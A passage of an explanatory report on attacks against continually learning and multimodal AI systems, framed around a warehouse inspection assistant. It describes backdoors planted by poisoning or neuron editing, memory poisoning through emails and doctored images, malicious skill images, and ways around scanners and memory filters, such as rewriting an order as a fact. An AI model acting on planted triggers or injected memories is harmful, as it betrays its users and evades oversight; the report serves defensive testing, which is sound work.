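L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos(g_b, g_c)

Δ limits how far the update can move the weights, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The cosine measures how closely the backdoor gradient g_b and the clean gradient g_c align. It was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the fixed trigger. Cui and colleagues conclude that if the alignment were perfect, fine-tuning could not weaken the backdoor. The formula supports this only when Δ is at most 2υG/β, so a larger update could still weaken the backdoor. The experiments covered only two rounds of fine-tuning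 on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The last column of the table includes replay of clean film reviews, and a further experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed how much that matters.

| Method used for mathematics and programming | Attack success rate | Film review accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Training with replay of film reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
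| Freezing part of the model | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both ways of preserving the old skill also preserved the backdoor. The replayed reviews contained no triggers, so an auditor who searched the replay buffer for poisoned examples would have found none. This result is the clearest evidence that preventing forgetting can help an attacker, but P-Trojan's trigger was designed to benefit from clean training, so other backdoors may benefit less.

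### What researchers have shown and what attackers have done

Backdoors are more dangerous in coding agents because an agent's output can include commands that the software then runs. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause an attacker's code to run on another person's computer. The report concerns the training developers do after a model's initial training, when a company adapts a downloaded model with its own or purchased data. The warehouse's Sunday updates belong to this stage.

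In another Microsoft paper from that month, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing only seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work through a command line. These neurons had little effect on the model's output before the edit. Afterwards, a trigger in the agent's input produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests, and the command never appeared in tests without a trigger. The trigger worked less often on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, in 51.0% of tests when the researchers fitted the edit with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The attacker needs write access to the weight file but no poisoned data, so a company that checks every training example could still miss this attack.

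Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could persist through safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead poisons the initial training data. According to a summary by Zeng and colleagues, the resulting backdoors run commands and survive clean post-training. *Kerkoporta* (2026) combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to plant backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, and tests them in three coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex.

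All of these are demonstrations by researchers. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing method. The real attacks reported that autumn used ordinary malicious software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's agent framework on PyPI, a public store of Python packages, stole login credentials when Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake coding extension that gave attackers lasting remote access.

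The word "backdoor" in that title means a hidden way into a computer, not behaviour that a model has learned. These incidents show that attackers can get malicious files into the places where developers download AI tools, but not that anyone has used that access to distribute poisoned weights. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger.

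### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

A tester can't check every possible sticker, but software can search for a patch that changes the model's answer. For each answer y, a common method for image classifiers finds a pattern p and a mask m (which marks the pixels that the pattern covers) that minimize

L(F((1 − m)x + mp), y) + c‖m‖₁

F is the model, and the first term is small when the patched picture x produces the answer y. The second term, weighted by c, penalizes large patches. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than all the others, the model may have a backdoor for that answer. The warehouse assistant has only three recommendations to compare, so an unusually small patch for "accept" would be harder to recognize than in a classifier with 100 categories.

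For language models, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It first gets the model to repeat text it memorized in training, since backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples. It then tests fragments of that text for two signs of a trigger. One is an unusual pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. In this pattern, the model processes the trigger tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The other sign is a sudden drop in the variety of likely answers. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too.

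Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 23%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, it recovered working triggers for most of the backdoored models but not all. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft has not yet explored using it on multimodal models. It would probably work poorly against Zeng and colleagues' attack, because editing a few neurons leaves no poisoned training text for the model to leak.

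Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that inspects the weights instead. Without an original model for comparison, it caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one checkpoint in 100 contained such a backdoor, about 9% of the alarms would be real. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model, because normal fine-tuning changes many weights while this attack makes large changes to a few. The comparison would be less useful against poisoned training data, which can also spread a backdoor over many weights.

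A company can also monitor the model's internal activity while it is in use, which doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger in advance. BadActs, a detector that Cui and colleagues tried against P-Trojan, caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. At 500 inspections a week, that would mean about 50 false alarms, and someone would have to decide what to do with the flagged cartons.

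### Removing a backdoor as deliberate forgetting

Once testers find a backdoor, they may try to make the model forget it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's training as three successive tasks: learning the legitimate task, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. Removal is complete when the backdoor has no remaining effect and the model performs about as well as one that never had it.

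They argue that the unlearning task must resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible while having little in common with the legitimate one. A simplified model shows why. Let φ(x) be the vector of features that the model extracts from a picture x, and let its output be w · φ(x), where w is the set of weights. One training step on example u changes the output for another picture b by

Δf(b) = ηe φ(u) · φ(b)

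where η is the step size and e is the error on u. If u and b have no features in common, the last product is zero and training on u does nothing to b. Ordinary photographs of cartons may therefore leave the response to the sticker almost unchanged. Photographs that do show the sticker, with correct labels, share its features and push the output the other way.

The formula also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which similar tasks cause more forgetting, while Cui and colleagues cite work in which they cause less. When tasks share features, training on one affects the other more strongly, but whether the effect is harmful depends on the answers each task requires. Correctly labelled stickers require a different answer from the backdoor, so training on them erases it, whereas P-Trojan's trigger makes clean training reinforce the backdoor.

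When testers don't know the trigger, they have to estimate it. BI-BAU, a method from Zhu and colleagues, alternates between estimating changes that resemble the trigger and training the model to ignore them. It needs a small set of clean examples. The researchers also extended it to multimodal contrastive models. They report that the attack success rate stayed low even after attempts to restore the backdoor.

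Earlier methods for removing backdoors were much less thorough. Zhu and colleagues tested three on models with various backdoors, and attack success rates fell to low levels. They then briefly trained the treated models on data with a few poisoned examples. In most cases, the success rate rose above 80%, while the same training mostly failed to implant a backdoor in models that had never had one. The older methods had evidently suppressed the response to the trigger without removing what the model had learned about it.

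### Why a clean scan expires with the next update

That result is especially worrying for a system that keeps learning. A scan on Saturday might find nothing in a purified model, but a few tampered cases in Sunday's update could restore the backdoor. Reactivating a backdoor doesn't always require tampered data. Guo and colleagues describe the latent backdoor as able to stay dormant until harmless training on a later task activates it, and *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues) presents an attack on pretrained models that uses fine-tuning itself as part of the attack. A scanner that looks for a working trigger before the update may therefore miss the backdoor.

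The warehouse's testers can measure part of this risk by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the assistant. They could photograph crushed cartons with and without an orange sticker, then include a few of the sticker photographs, labelled "accept", in one update. After each later update with clean data, they would compare how often the copy accepts crushed cartons with the sticker and without it. They would make the same comparison on a second copy that never learned the backdoor, to check whether the sticker simply hides the damage.

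Running the same test with and without replay would show whether the company's protection against forgetting prolongs the backdoor. Because the testers know that the copy has a backdoor, they should also scan it after every update to see in which weeks the scanner misses it. If the backdoor seems to disappear, they can briefly retrain both this copy and the clean one on a few sticker photographs. If the backdoored copy relearns the trigger much faster, it has probably retained some of the backdoor.

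## Testing agents that store what they see and hear

The warehouse assistant saves notes about suppliers all week, so the same photograph can lead to a different recommendation on Friday than on Monday, even though nobody has retrained the model in between. Comparing the model before and after each Sunday's update would therefore miss some changes in the assistant's behavior.

### Whether stored notes count as continual learning

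Some agents keep skills as well as notes. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and pictures, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills online, and some agents write their own from tasks they have completed. Researchers sometimes call writing skills this way continual learning, as in the title of the paper on XSkill, a system that extracts skills from a multimodal agent's earlier attempts.

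An agent's answer to a request x has the form

F(x, R(x, M); θ)

where θ is the model's weights, M is everything in memory, and R is the software that picks the relevant items. Retraining changes θ, while saving a note changes M. Either can change the answer, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell which of them happened.

Strictly speaking, continual learning requires training, so saving notes and skills doesn't qualify. New notes don't cause catastrophic forgetting, and elastic weight consolidation can't protect a list of notes, so experiments on weight updates are weak evidence about memory, and vice versa. When planning tests, though, weight updates and memory changes can be treated alike, because a result holds only for the weights and memory the agent had at the time.

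Some memory systems fall between a list of notes and continual learning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemT-1.0, which stores memories by repeatedly updating a matrix of numbers while its trained parameters stay fixed. Nobody can find a false fact by reading that matrix, so testing MemT-1.0 is more like testing a continual-learning system than checking a list of notes.

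### One photograph, three weeks later

Suppose a thief working for a supplier prints "The returns desk has moved to Unit 9, Canal Road" on a pallet's wrapping. A worker sends the assistant a photo of the pallet because one corner is torn. The assistant correctly recommends repacking but also saves a note that returns now go to Unit 9. The note doesn't include the source, so it reads like a fact about the company.

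Three weeks later, another worker asks the assistant for a shipping label to send a faulty printer back to a different firm. The software turns the request into a vector and retrieves the notes with the closest vectors, including the one about returns, so the assistant puts the thief's address on the label.

The printer has nothing to do with the pallet, but the software retrieves the note only if it resembles the request. A broad false note resembles more requests, so it is more dangerous than one about a single delivery. Filters would have trouble catching the start or the end of this attack, because an address on a pallet and a request for a label are both normal. Lin and colleagues point out that a detector limited to a single exchange never covers both.

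The chance that the whole attack works is

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If the three chances were 90%, 50% and 60%, for example, the attack would succeed 27% of the time. Reporting only the 60% would make the risk look more than twice as high as it is, so testers should measure all three.

Storing a claim can also make it more persuasive. In one test that Lin and colleagues describe, agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

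### False memories sent by email

Memory poisoning originally required a lot of access. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, needed permission to write to the memory store, but MINJA, from 2025, needed only ordinary queries to the agent. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA's success rates were above 95% for planting a record and above 70% for the attack, but adds that a later paper described the test conditions as idealized.

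An outsider may need only the victim's email address to plant a false memory in an agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information by email and calendar invite to five memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each running on four language models. The agents stored it about 98% of the time. When a user later made an ordinary request, the false memory changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, at 28% to 63%, probably because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts.

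Torres and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT to look for prompt injection in emails. It caught 85% of the attack emails written as orders, but only 6% of those written as false statements of fact or polite requests.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. An attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a new session. Their attack generator, MemGhost, was limited to one email per case and got no feedback from the target. It met all three conditions in 87.5% of 56 cases against the personal agent OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4 in the background. Its success rates against two other personal agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, were 80.4% and 82.1%.

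The researchers then simulated a cautious user who questions the agent. The table compares this with ordinary use, in which the user asks the agent to check the inbox.

| Agent and user | Stored | Hidden from the user | Affected later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, ordinary user | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, cautious user | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
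| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, ordinary user | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, cautious user | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

For OpenClaw, the false memory still affected later behaviour in nearly half the cases, although the last column makes caution look like an almost complete solution. The questions mostly exposed the attack without stopping it, so the user would still have had to find the note and delete it.

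Consumer products have the same weakness. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false facts about a user in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. A year later, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had used to try to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The findings show that people outside research are trying to plant memories, but not how often they succeed, because Microsoft counted only attempts.

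Less is known about how long planted memories last. TechRadar describes an assistant recommending a fake travel agency a month after reading a web page, but this is a scenario written by the security company Forcepoint, not a measurement. Zhang and colleagues tested recall in a new session, without a long wait. Torres and colleagues used a memory built from 32 emails and calendar events, while an agent in a warehouse might collect thousands of notes. A false note could stay in a memory that size for months, but the software would have many more true notes to choose from each time it retrieved a few.

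### False memories planted through pictures

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes LUCID, an attack that poisons an agent's memory using only images. LUCID slightly alters a photo that a user shares, so that the agent stores it as if it showed something else. An agent might remember a healthy meal as a fattening one and later give bad diet advice. The attacker needs no access to the agent, because LUCID computes the changes on public image encoders and relies on them to work on the agent's model too.

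LUCID worked on five memory systems. When the conversation already described the true image, 61.6% of the agents' later answers resembled the attacker's chosen image. Storing the attacker's image itself raised this only slightly, to 67.9%. When the image introduced a new topic, the agents repeated the false claim 58.4% of the time. These results fit the earlier finding that images that make a model misdescribe them transfer between models more easily than image jailbreaks do.

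The 61.6% overstates the practical damage, because the share of correct answers fell by only about 17 percentage points. Many questions could be answered from the text of the conversation, which the attack didn't change. The results for individual memory systems are also imprecise. On new topics, they all match fractions of 16, so each may be based on 16 test questions. With that many questions, the 95% Wilson interval for UniversalRAG's score of 56% would be 33% to 77%.

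Few people could use LUCID against the warehouse, because the attacker has to change the image file after the camera takes the picture, for example through a malicious component in the phone's software. A supplier with a label printer can't control individual pixels in the photo and would do better with a readable notice like the one about Unit 9.

### An image that still works after deletion

In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) altered images so that a model that has seen one behaves normally for several turns, then gives the attacker's message when the user raises a chosen topic. Deleting the image from the conversation ends their version of the attack.

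Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, developed a version of the attack that survives deletion of the picture. As a language model processes each token, it computes vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on that token. The software stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. A picture influences the keys and values of the words that follow it, so some of that influence remains if the software removes the picture but keeps the rest of the cache.

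The researchers optimized images for this situation. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a question such as which stock to buy produced the attacker's answer about 80–90% of the time for two messages and 40–60% for two others, although the model could no longer access the image. The attack failed when they kept the same conversation but replaced the cache with one built from the clean image. Because the attack depended on the cache, an auditor who read the transcript would find nothing wrong.

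The attacker needs the model's weights, and the experiments covered single conversations. The attack would matter more in a system that saves its cache between sessions. Lin and colleagues describe a recommender that does this with users' profiles. Removing the image and rebuilding the cache from the text should stop the attack, but rebuilding takes time and can reduce accuracy on long reasoning tasks.

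### Skills with malicious pictures

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests what happens when an agent installs a skill with tampered teaching images. The researchers started with 28 harmless skills, including one that allocates warehouse picking batches from bin labels. They made 36 malicious versions by adding instructions disguised as ordinary notes or interface labels to the images. The text of each skill directs the agent to the image but never states the harmful action. They paired each version with three ordinary tasks, making 108 cases. The attacks aimed to steal data, gain privileges, tamper with the finished work, make lasting changes to the system, or destroy files and records.

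The researchers ran every case on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. For comparison, they wrote the same malicious instructions into the skill's text and left its pictures clean.

| Harness and model | Success through text | Success through pictures | Picture attack succeeded and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 81.5% | 72.2% |
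| Codex, Kimi-K3 | 14.8% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Claude Code, Kimi-K3 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| All nine combinations | 26.7% | 43.1% | 36.5% |

Picture attacks worked better than text attacks in all nine combinations, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a picture. The picture attacks were also disguised and preceded by written guidance, while the text attacks stated the harmful action openly. A well-disguised text attack might narrow the gap.

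The attack relied on both the text and the pictures. With clean pictures, it never succeeded on Kimi-K3. With the malicious pictures but the original text, its success rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4% in Codex and from 17.6% to 1.9% in Claude Code. A tester who checked the text and the pictures separately would have seen little or no danger.

Records of the agents' actions suggest that models resist these attacks for different reasons. In Claude Code, Kimi-K3 noticed the malicious instruction in 99.1% of cases but tried to carry it out in only 17.6%. The older Kimi-K2.6 noticed it in 53.7% of cases and tried to carry it out in 50.9%, so it was safe mainly when it missed the instruction. Better vision could make such a model more dangerous by helping it notice more malicious instructions.

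Scanners that inspect skills before installation did not help. All five flagged a slightly smaller share of the malicious packages than of the clean ones. The best flagged 11.1% of the malicious packages and 14.3% of the clean ones.

These skills were already malicious when the agent installed them, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent would turn a misleading picture it encountered in its own work into a harmful skill. The 108 cases come from only 36 malicious packages, so they provide less evidence than 108 independent cases would.

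### Right answers that ignore the photograph

Retraining can also change how much a multimodal model relies on each input. Suppose the warehouse assistant still accepts and rejects the right cartons after a year of updates, but now bases its answers mostly on the typed comment. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect the change if the test comments were truthful.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, measured this by hiding one source of evidence at a time, such as the picture or the text that software had read from it. The model's reliance on source m is

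qₘ = (loss without m − loss with everything) / (sum of these increases over all sources)

They compared these shares before and after later updates. Hidden forgetting means that accuracy barely falls while the shares change a lot.

In a pilot study, a multimodal model learned eight kinds of task in sequence. Ordinary further training reduced accuracy on earlier tasks by 2.72% on average. Training the model to keep its old answers reduced the loss to 1.57%, but 66.3% of the slices of test data then showed hidden forgetting, compared with 14.4% for ordinary training. Part of that gap comes from the definition of hidden forgetting, which excludes slices with a large loss of accuracy. The shift towards relying on what was usually true was greatest for charts, documents and text in pictures, where the model often still gave the right answer.

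The threat model can therefore become outdated even if the assistant's accuracy doesn't drop. If the assistant relies more on comments, someone with a stolen login has more influence than before, and a supplier who tampers with the packaging has less. Image attacks might then succeed less often, and a tester could mistake this for better resistance when the model just relies less on photographs. To check, the tester can keep the comment fixed, swap a photograph of an intact carton for one of a crushed carton, and see whether the recommendation changes.

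The pilot study included no attacker, so it doesn't show that hidden forgetting makes attacks succeed more often, or that someone could cause it with poisoned data. Chen, Xiao and Tang's remedy penalizes updates that change the model's reliance on each source, and they report that it greatly reduces hidden forgetting. But if an earlier update had already taught the model to rely on the comment over the photograph, the penalty would help preserve that reliance.

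### Poisoning multimodal models over many updates

Researchers have planted backdoors in multimodal models, but mostly in a single round of training. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents two such attacks, one designed for attackers who don't have the original training data. *ProjLens* (2026) studies backdoors with a trigger in the image, which an attacker can plant by altering a small number of fine-tuning examples. Shadowcast, an attack described in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, uses a few poisoned examples to make a model misidentify things or write subtly persuasive falsehoods.

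A search of the preprint server arXiv found studies of attacks on continually trained multimodal models, but none in which researchers poisoned such a model and followed it through a series of updates. This suggests that there are very few such studies, though one search can't prove that none exist. The warehouse's testers can't assume that results on image classifiers or text models also apply to multimodal models, because a multimodal update might change the encoder, the projector, the language model or all three.

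There is more work on multimodal agents with memory, as LUCID shows, but it is recent. Gaba, Motwani and colleagues found in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) that earlier surveys usually focus on one part of the problem, such as prompt injection or attacks on multimodal models, rather than on how varied inputs, memory and tools interact.

### Recording, reviewing and removing memories

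The best-tested defence is review before storage. Torres and colleagues built a filter with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, trust r, identifiable origin o and type t. An instruction has a type score of 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. The filter stores the memory if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

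In an email from an untrusted sender, with an origin score of 0.2, an order to send all returns to Unit 9 scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 on the second test, and the filter rejects it. A statement that the returns desk has moved to Unit 9 counts as contact information and scores only 0.08. If the statement looks essential, it also passes the first test, even with no trust. An attacker can therefore get past the filter by rewriting an order as a fact, which may help explain why this level still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

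The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks the first. It cut the share of attacks stored to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Adding a check when the agent retrieves a memory brought overall attack success below 12% on the other three models and to 20% on Llama. The agents' usefulness fell only slightly. None of the attackers knew about the defence, so these figures probably overstate how well it works.

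A filter like this depends on a correct record of the source, which is difficult to keep for photographs. The filter gives a user's own statement an origin score of 1, which makes the second test always come out at zero. If the warehouse's software listed the worker as the source of the pallet photograph, even a direct order printed on the wrapping would pass that test. The record should therefore list the person who took the picture separately from the person who controlled the words in it, and the software should keep the original picture with the note.

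Reviewing only a note's text may miss a doctored picture. In the LUCID tests, a language model that checked captions before storage had no effect, because the false captions sounded plausible. Blurring the pictures first cut average attack success from 35.9% to 15.6%. A warehouse would have to check that blurring didn't also hide small tears. Blurring also wouldn't stop a notice in large print.

Expiry dates limit how long an undetected false note can do harm, but how well they work depends on how they are set. Lin and colleagues warn that a system that keeps frequently used or recent notes may preserve a false one while discarding true ones. They also describe an attack in which later memory updates renew the planted content. Measuring a note's age from the date of the original photograph would prevent an agent from postponing the note's expiry by repeating it.

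Rollback restores an earlier copy of the memory. It works even if nobody knows which note is false, but it also loses every true note saved since then. Deleting selected notes avoids that loss but can leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from them. In a study of agents that build new skills from old ones, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

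Lin and colleagues find that few evaluations test prevention, containment and recovery together. The warehouse's testers could test all three by planting the Unit 9 note in a copy of the assistant and letting it work for a month while a clean copy did the same tasks. They would then delete the note and everything the records link to it, and ask both copies for shipping labels. If only the first copy still used the thief's address, the testers would look for a summary or skill that the records had not linked to the note, and for inspections that were based on the note and had already entered a Sunday update.

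## Checking what has been mathematically proved

Unlike the tests described so far, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Anyone relying on one has to check how closely the real system matches those assumptions. Proofs exist for both kinds of system that the Oulu researchers called under-studied. For continual learning, they put an upper limit on the damage that poisoned updates can do to simple models. For multimodal models, they provide certificates, mostly for systems that choose from a short list of answers.

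### Poisoning as a game

Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse learning methods that penalize changes to the weights. A model learns T tasks in sequence, one per update. Update t starts from the previous weights θₜ₋₁ and produces

θₜ = the θ that minimizes Lₜ(θ) + ½ (θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (θ − θₜ₋₁)

Lₜ is the average loss on the new data. Hₜ is a matrix that sets how strongly the method penalizes moving the weights in each direction. If its diagonal entries are the weights' importance scores times λ and all other entries are zero, the formula becomes elastic weight consolidation.

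The defender chooses Hₜ, and the attacker changes the data by an amount ηₜ. The two play the game

min over Hₜ, max over ηₜ, of Rₜ(θₜ), with the average of ‖ηₜ‖² at most M

Rₜ is the excess risk, which is the model's loss on all the tasks so far minus the lowest loss any single set of weights could achieve on them. M is the attacker's budget for each poisoned task. The attacker knows the current weights and data, so a guarantee against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. Hu and Duan count a defence as successful if the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows, which they call convergence. Their attacker wants to make the model worse in general, so the theory doesn't cover backdoors.

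Attacks can be classified by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to T, as when someone poisons one week in ten forever. It is infrequent if K never exceeds some fixed number, however long the system runs. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly or not at all. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while a non-shifted attack adds errors that average to zero.

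The terms "bounded" and "infrequent" can mislead because they describe long-run growth. A fixed budget counts as bounded even if it is enormous, and 1,000 poisoned weeks count as infrequent if there are never any more.

| Attack | Warehouse example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | A bribed worker confirms some crushed cartons as sound every week | Convergence cannot always be guaranteed |
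| Frequent, unbounded, non-shifted | An intruder adds random errors every week, and they keep getting larger | Convergence cannot always be guaranteed |
| Infrequent, even if unbounded | An intruder has access to the database for a few weeks | Convergence, if the system compares successive updates |
| Frequent, bounded, non-shifted | An intruder adds random errors of limited size every week | Convergence, which a second defence can speed up |

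### Why some attacks rule out a guarantee

Hu and Duan's proof uses a model with a single weight. Suppose that weight is the assistant's estimate of how heavy a supplier's cartons are, in kilograms, and that the true average is 20. Each week brings one reading, yₜ, and the update formula reduces to

θₜ = cθₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)yₜ

where c lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the penalty. If the estimate starts at 10, c is ½ and every reading is 20, the estimate goes to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20. If an attacker adds 2 to every reading, it goes to 16, 19 and 20.5, and approaches 22.

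The defender can use a different c each week, but this doesn't help. If Δ is the amount the attacker adds, the average error after T weeks is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(starting error − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the error settles at Δ. If it doesn't, part of the starting error remains forever, even when nobody attacks. Nobody can resolve the problem from the readings alone, because genuine readings from a supplier whose cartons weigh 22 kg would look the same.

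Errors that are not shifted in one direction normally cancel out. The final estimate is a weighted average of T readings, which can reduce the variance of their errors by a factor of at most T. If the attacker's variance grows in proportion to T, averaging more readings does not make the estimate more accurate.

The abstract of *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* states that "no defense succeeds" in these cases, but the theorem is weaker. It establishes that for some problems, such as the one above, no method of this form can guarantee convergence. Other problems may be easier. The theorem also doesn't cover defences of a different form, such as having someone at the warehouse weigh ten cartons and compare the average with the model's estimate.

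The proof also assumes that the attacker poisons every task. If only one week in ten were poisoned and the model took a plain average, the estimate would still be 0.2 kg too high, so a similar limit may well apply. But the proof doesn't rule out a better defence against an attacker who poisons only some tasks. An estimate that never converges to the true value can also still be accurate enough for the warehouse, for example if Δ is 10 grams.

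### Comparing two updates

Rejecting any update that moves the weights unusually far is a natural defence against infrequent attacks, but it can also block a legitimate update that corrects damage from an attack the system missed. For example, if an earlier attack raised the carton estimate to 40, the next legitimate reading of 20 would cause a large change, and this simple defence would reject the correction.

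Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification avoids this by combining the last two changes in the weights:

dₜ = ‖D₁(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − D₂(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂)‖

The defender calculates the matrices D₁ and D₂ so that the influence of the older weights, θₜ₋₂, cancels. In the carton example, the score is exactly |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|, the difference between the last two readings, whether the estimate beforehand was 20 or 40.

If the score jumps, either of the two tasks could have caused it, so the algorithm discards both updates and returns to θₜ₋₂. This is safe but wasteful, because the warehouse could lose 20 weeks of learning from ten poisoned weeks in a year.

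The method also has to store about 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p weights, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ for a model with 7 billion weights. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix makes storage manageable, but the score is then approximate.

### What the error bound promises

For the theoretical version of this defence, Hu and Duan choose a threshold that honest data would exceed at any point in the run with probability at most ε. (Here ε is the allowed probability of a false alarm, not the limit on pixel changes from earlier sections.) They prove that the final excess risk is at most of the order

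K² / (εT)

The carton example shows where each part comes from. Let σ be the standard deviation of honest readings. An attack that stays below the threshold can change a reading by at most about σ√(T/ε). The penalties make the model behave much like an average of all its data, so one task has about 1/T of the total influence. If K attacks all push the same way, they move the estimate by about Kσ√(T/ε)/T. Squaring this gives σ²K²/(εT).

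With ε fixed and constants ignored, K²/T is 1 when 10 of 100 tasks are poisoned and 0.01 when 10 of 10,000 are. At one update a week, the warehouse would need 192 years to reach 10,000 tasks. A recommender that updates every five minutes would need about five weeks, but the guarantee improves only if the number of poisoned updates stays at 10. If the attacker keeps poisoning a tenth of the updates, K reaches 1,000 and K²/T rises to 100.

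A smaller ε reduces false alarms but weakens the bound. With ε at 5%, the first two figures become 20 times larger.

The threshold can be very high. In the carton example it is σ√(2T/ε). If untampered readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, then over 100 weeks at a 5% false-alarm probability the threshold is almost 32 kg. An intruder could add 25 kg to a 20 kg carton without setting off the alarm. The threshold is this high because it has to work for noise of any shape. If the readings followed a normal distribution, a threshold of about 2.5 kg would be enough. Hu and Duan prove a tighter version for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

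The guarantee may also depend on when the attacks happen. Suppose an intruder adds 40 kg to the reading three weeks in a row. The first heavy reading sets off the alarm, and the algorithm discards it along with the unaltered reading from the week before. That leaves the algorithm without the update it needs for the next comparison, so it accepts the second heavy reading for now. The third heavy reading resembles the second, so the score stays low. When an unaltered reading arrives, the alarm goes off again, and the algorithm discards that reading and the third heavy one but keeps the second.

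The published proof is about how one poisoned task would affect the next score. It doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with both tasks in a pair. Until someone extends the proof, testers should assume it doesn't apply to attacks in consecutive weeks.

The bound also applies only to linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their input features. It assumes that all the tasks share the same correct weights, which doesn't fit a warehouse that adds new kinds of damage. A substantial share of the tasks must also carry information about every feature, and a kind of damage that appears twice a year may not meet this condition. Finally, the bound covers only attacks that change the labels, such as a worker confirming wrong answers, and not a supplier tampering with what the camera sees.

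### Spreading the sensitivity

Rejecting poisoned updates doesn't help when every update is poisoned, because the system would learn nothing. For frequent, bounded, non-shifted attacks, Hu and Duan keep every update and change the penalties. Random errors of limited size would eventually average out, and the new penalties are meant to make this happen sooner.

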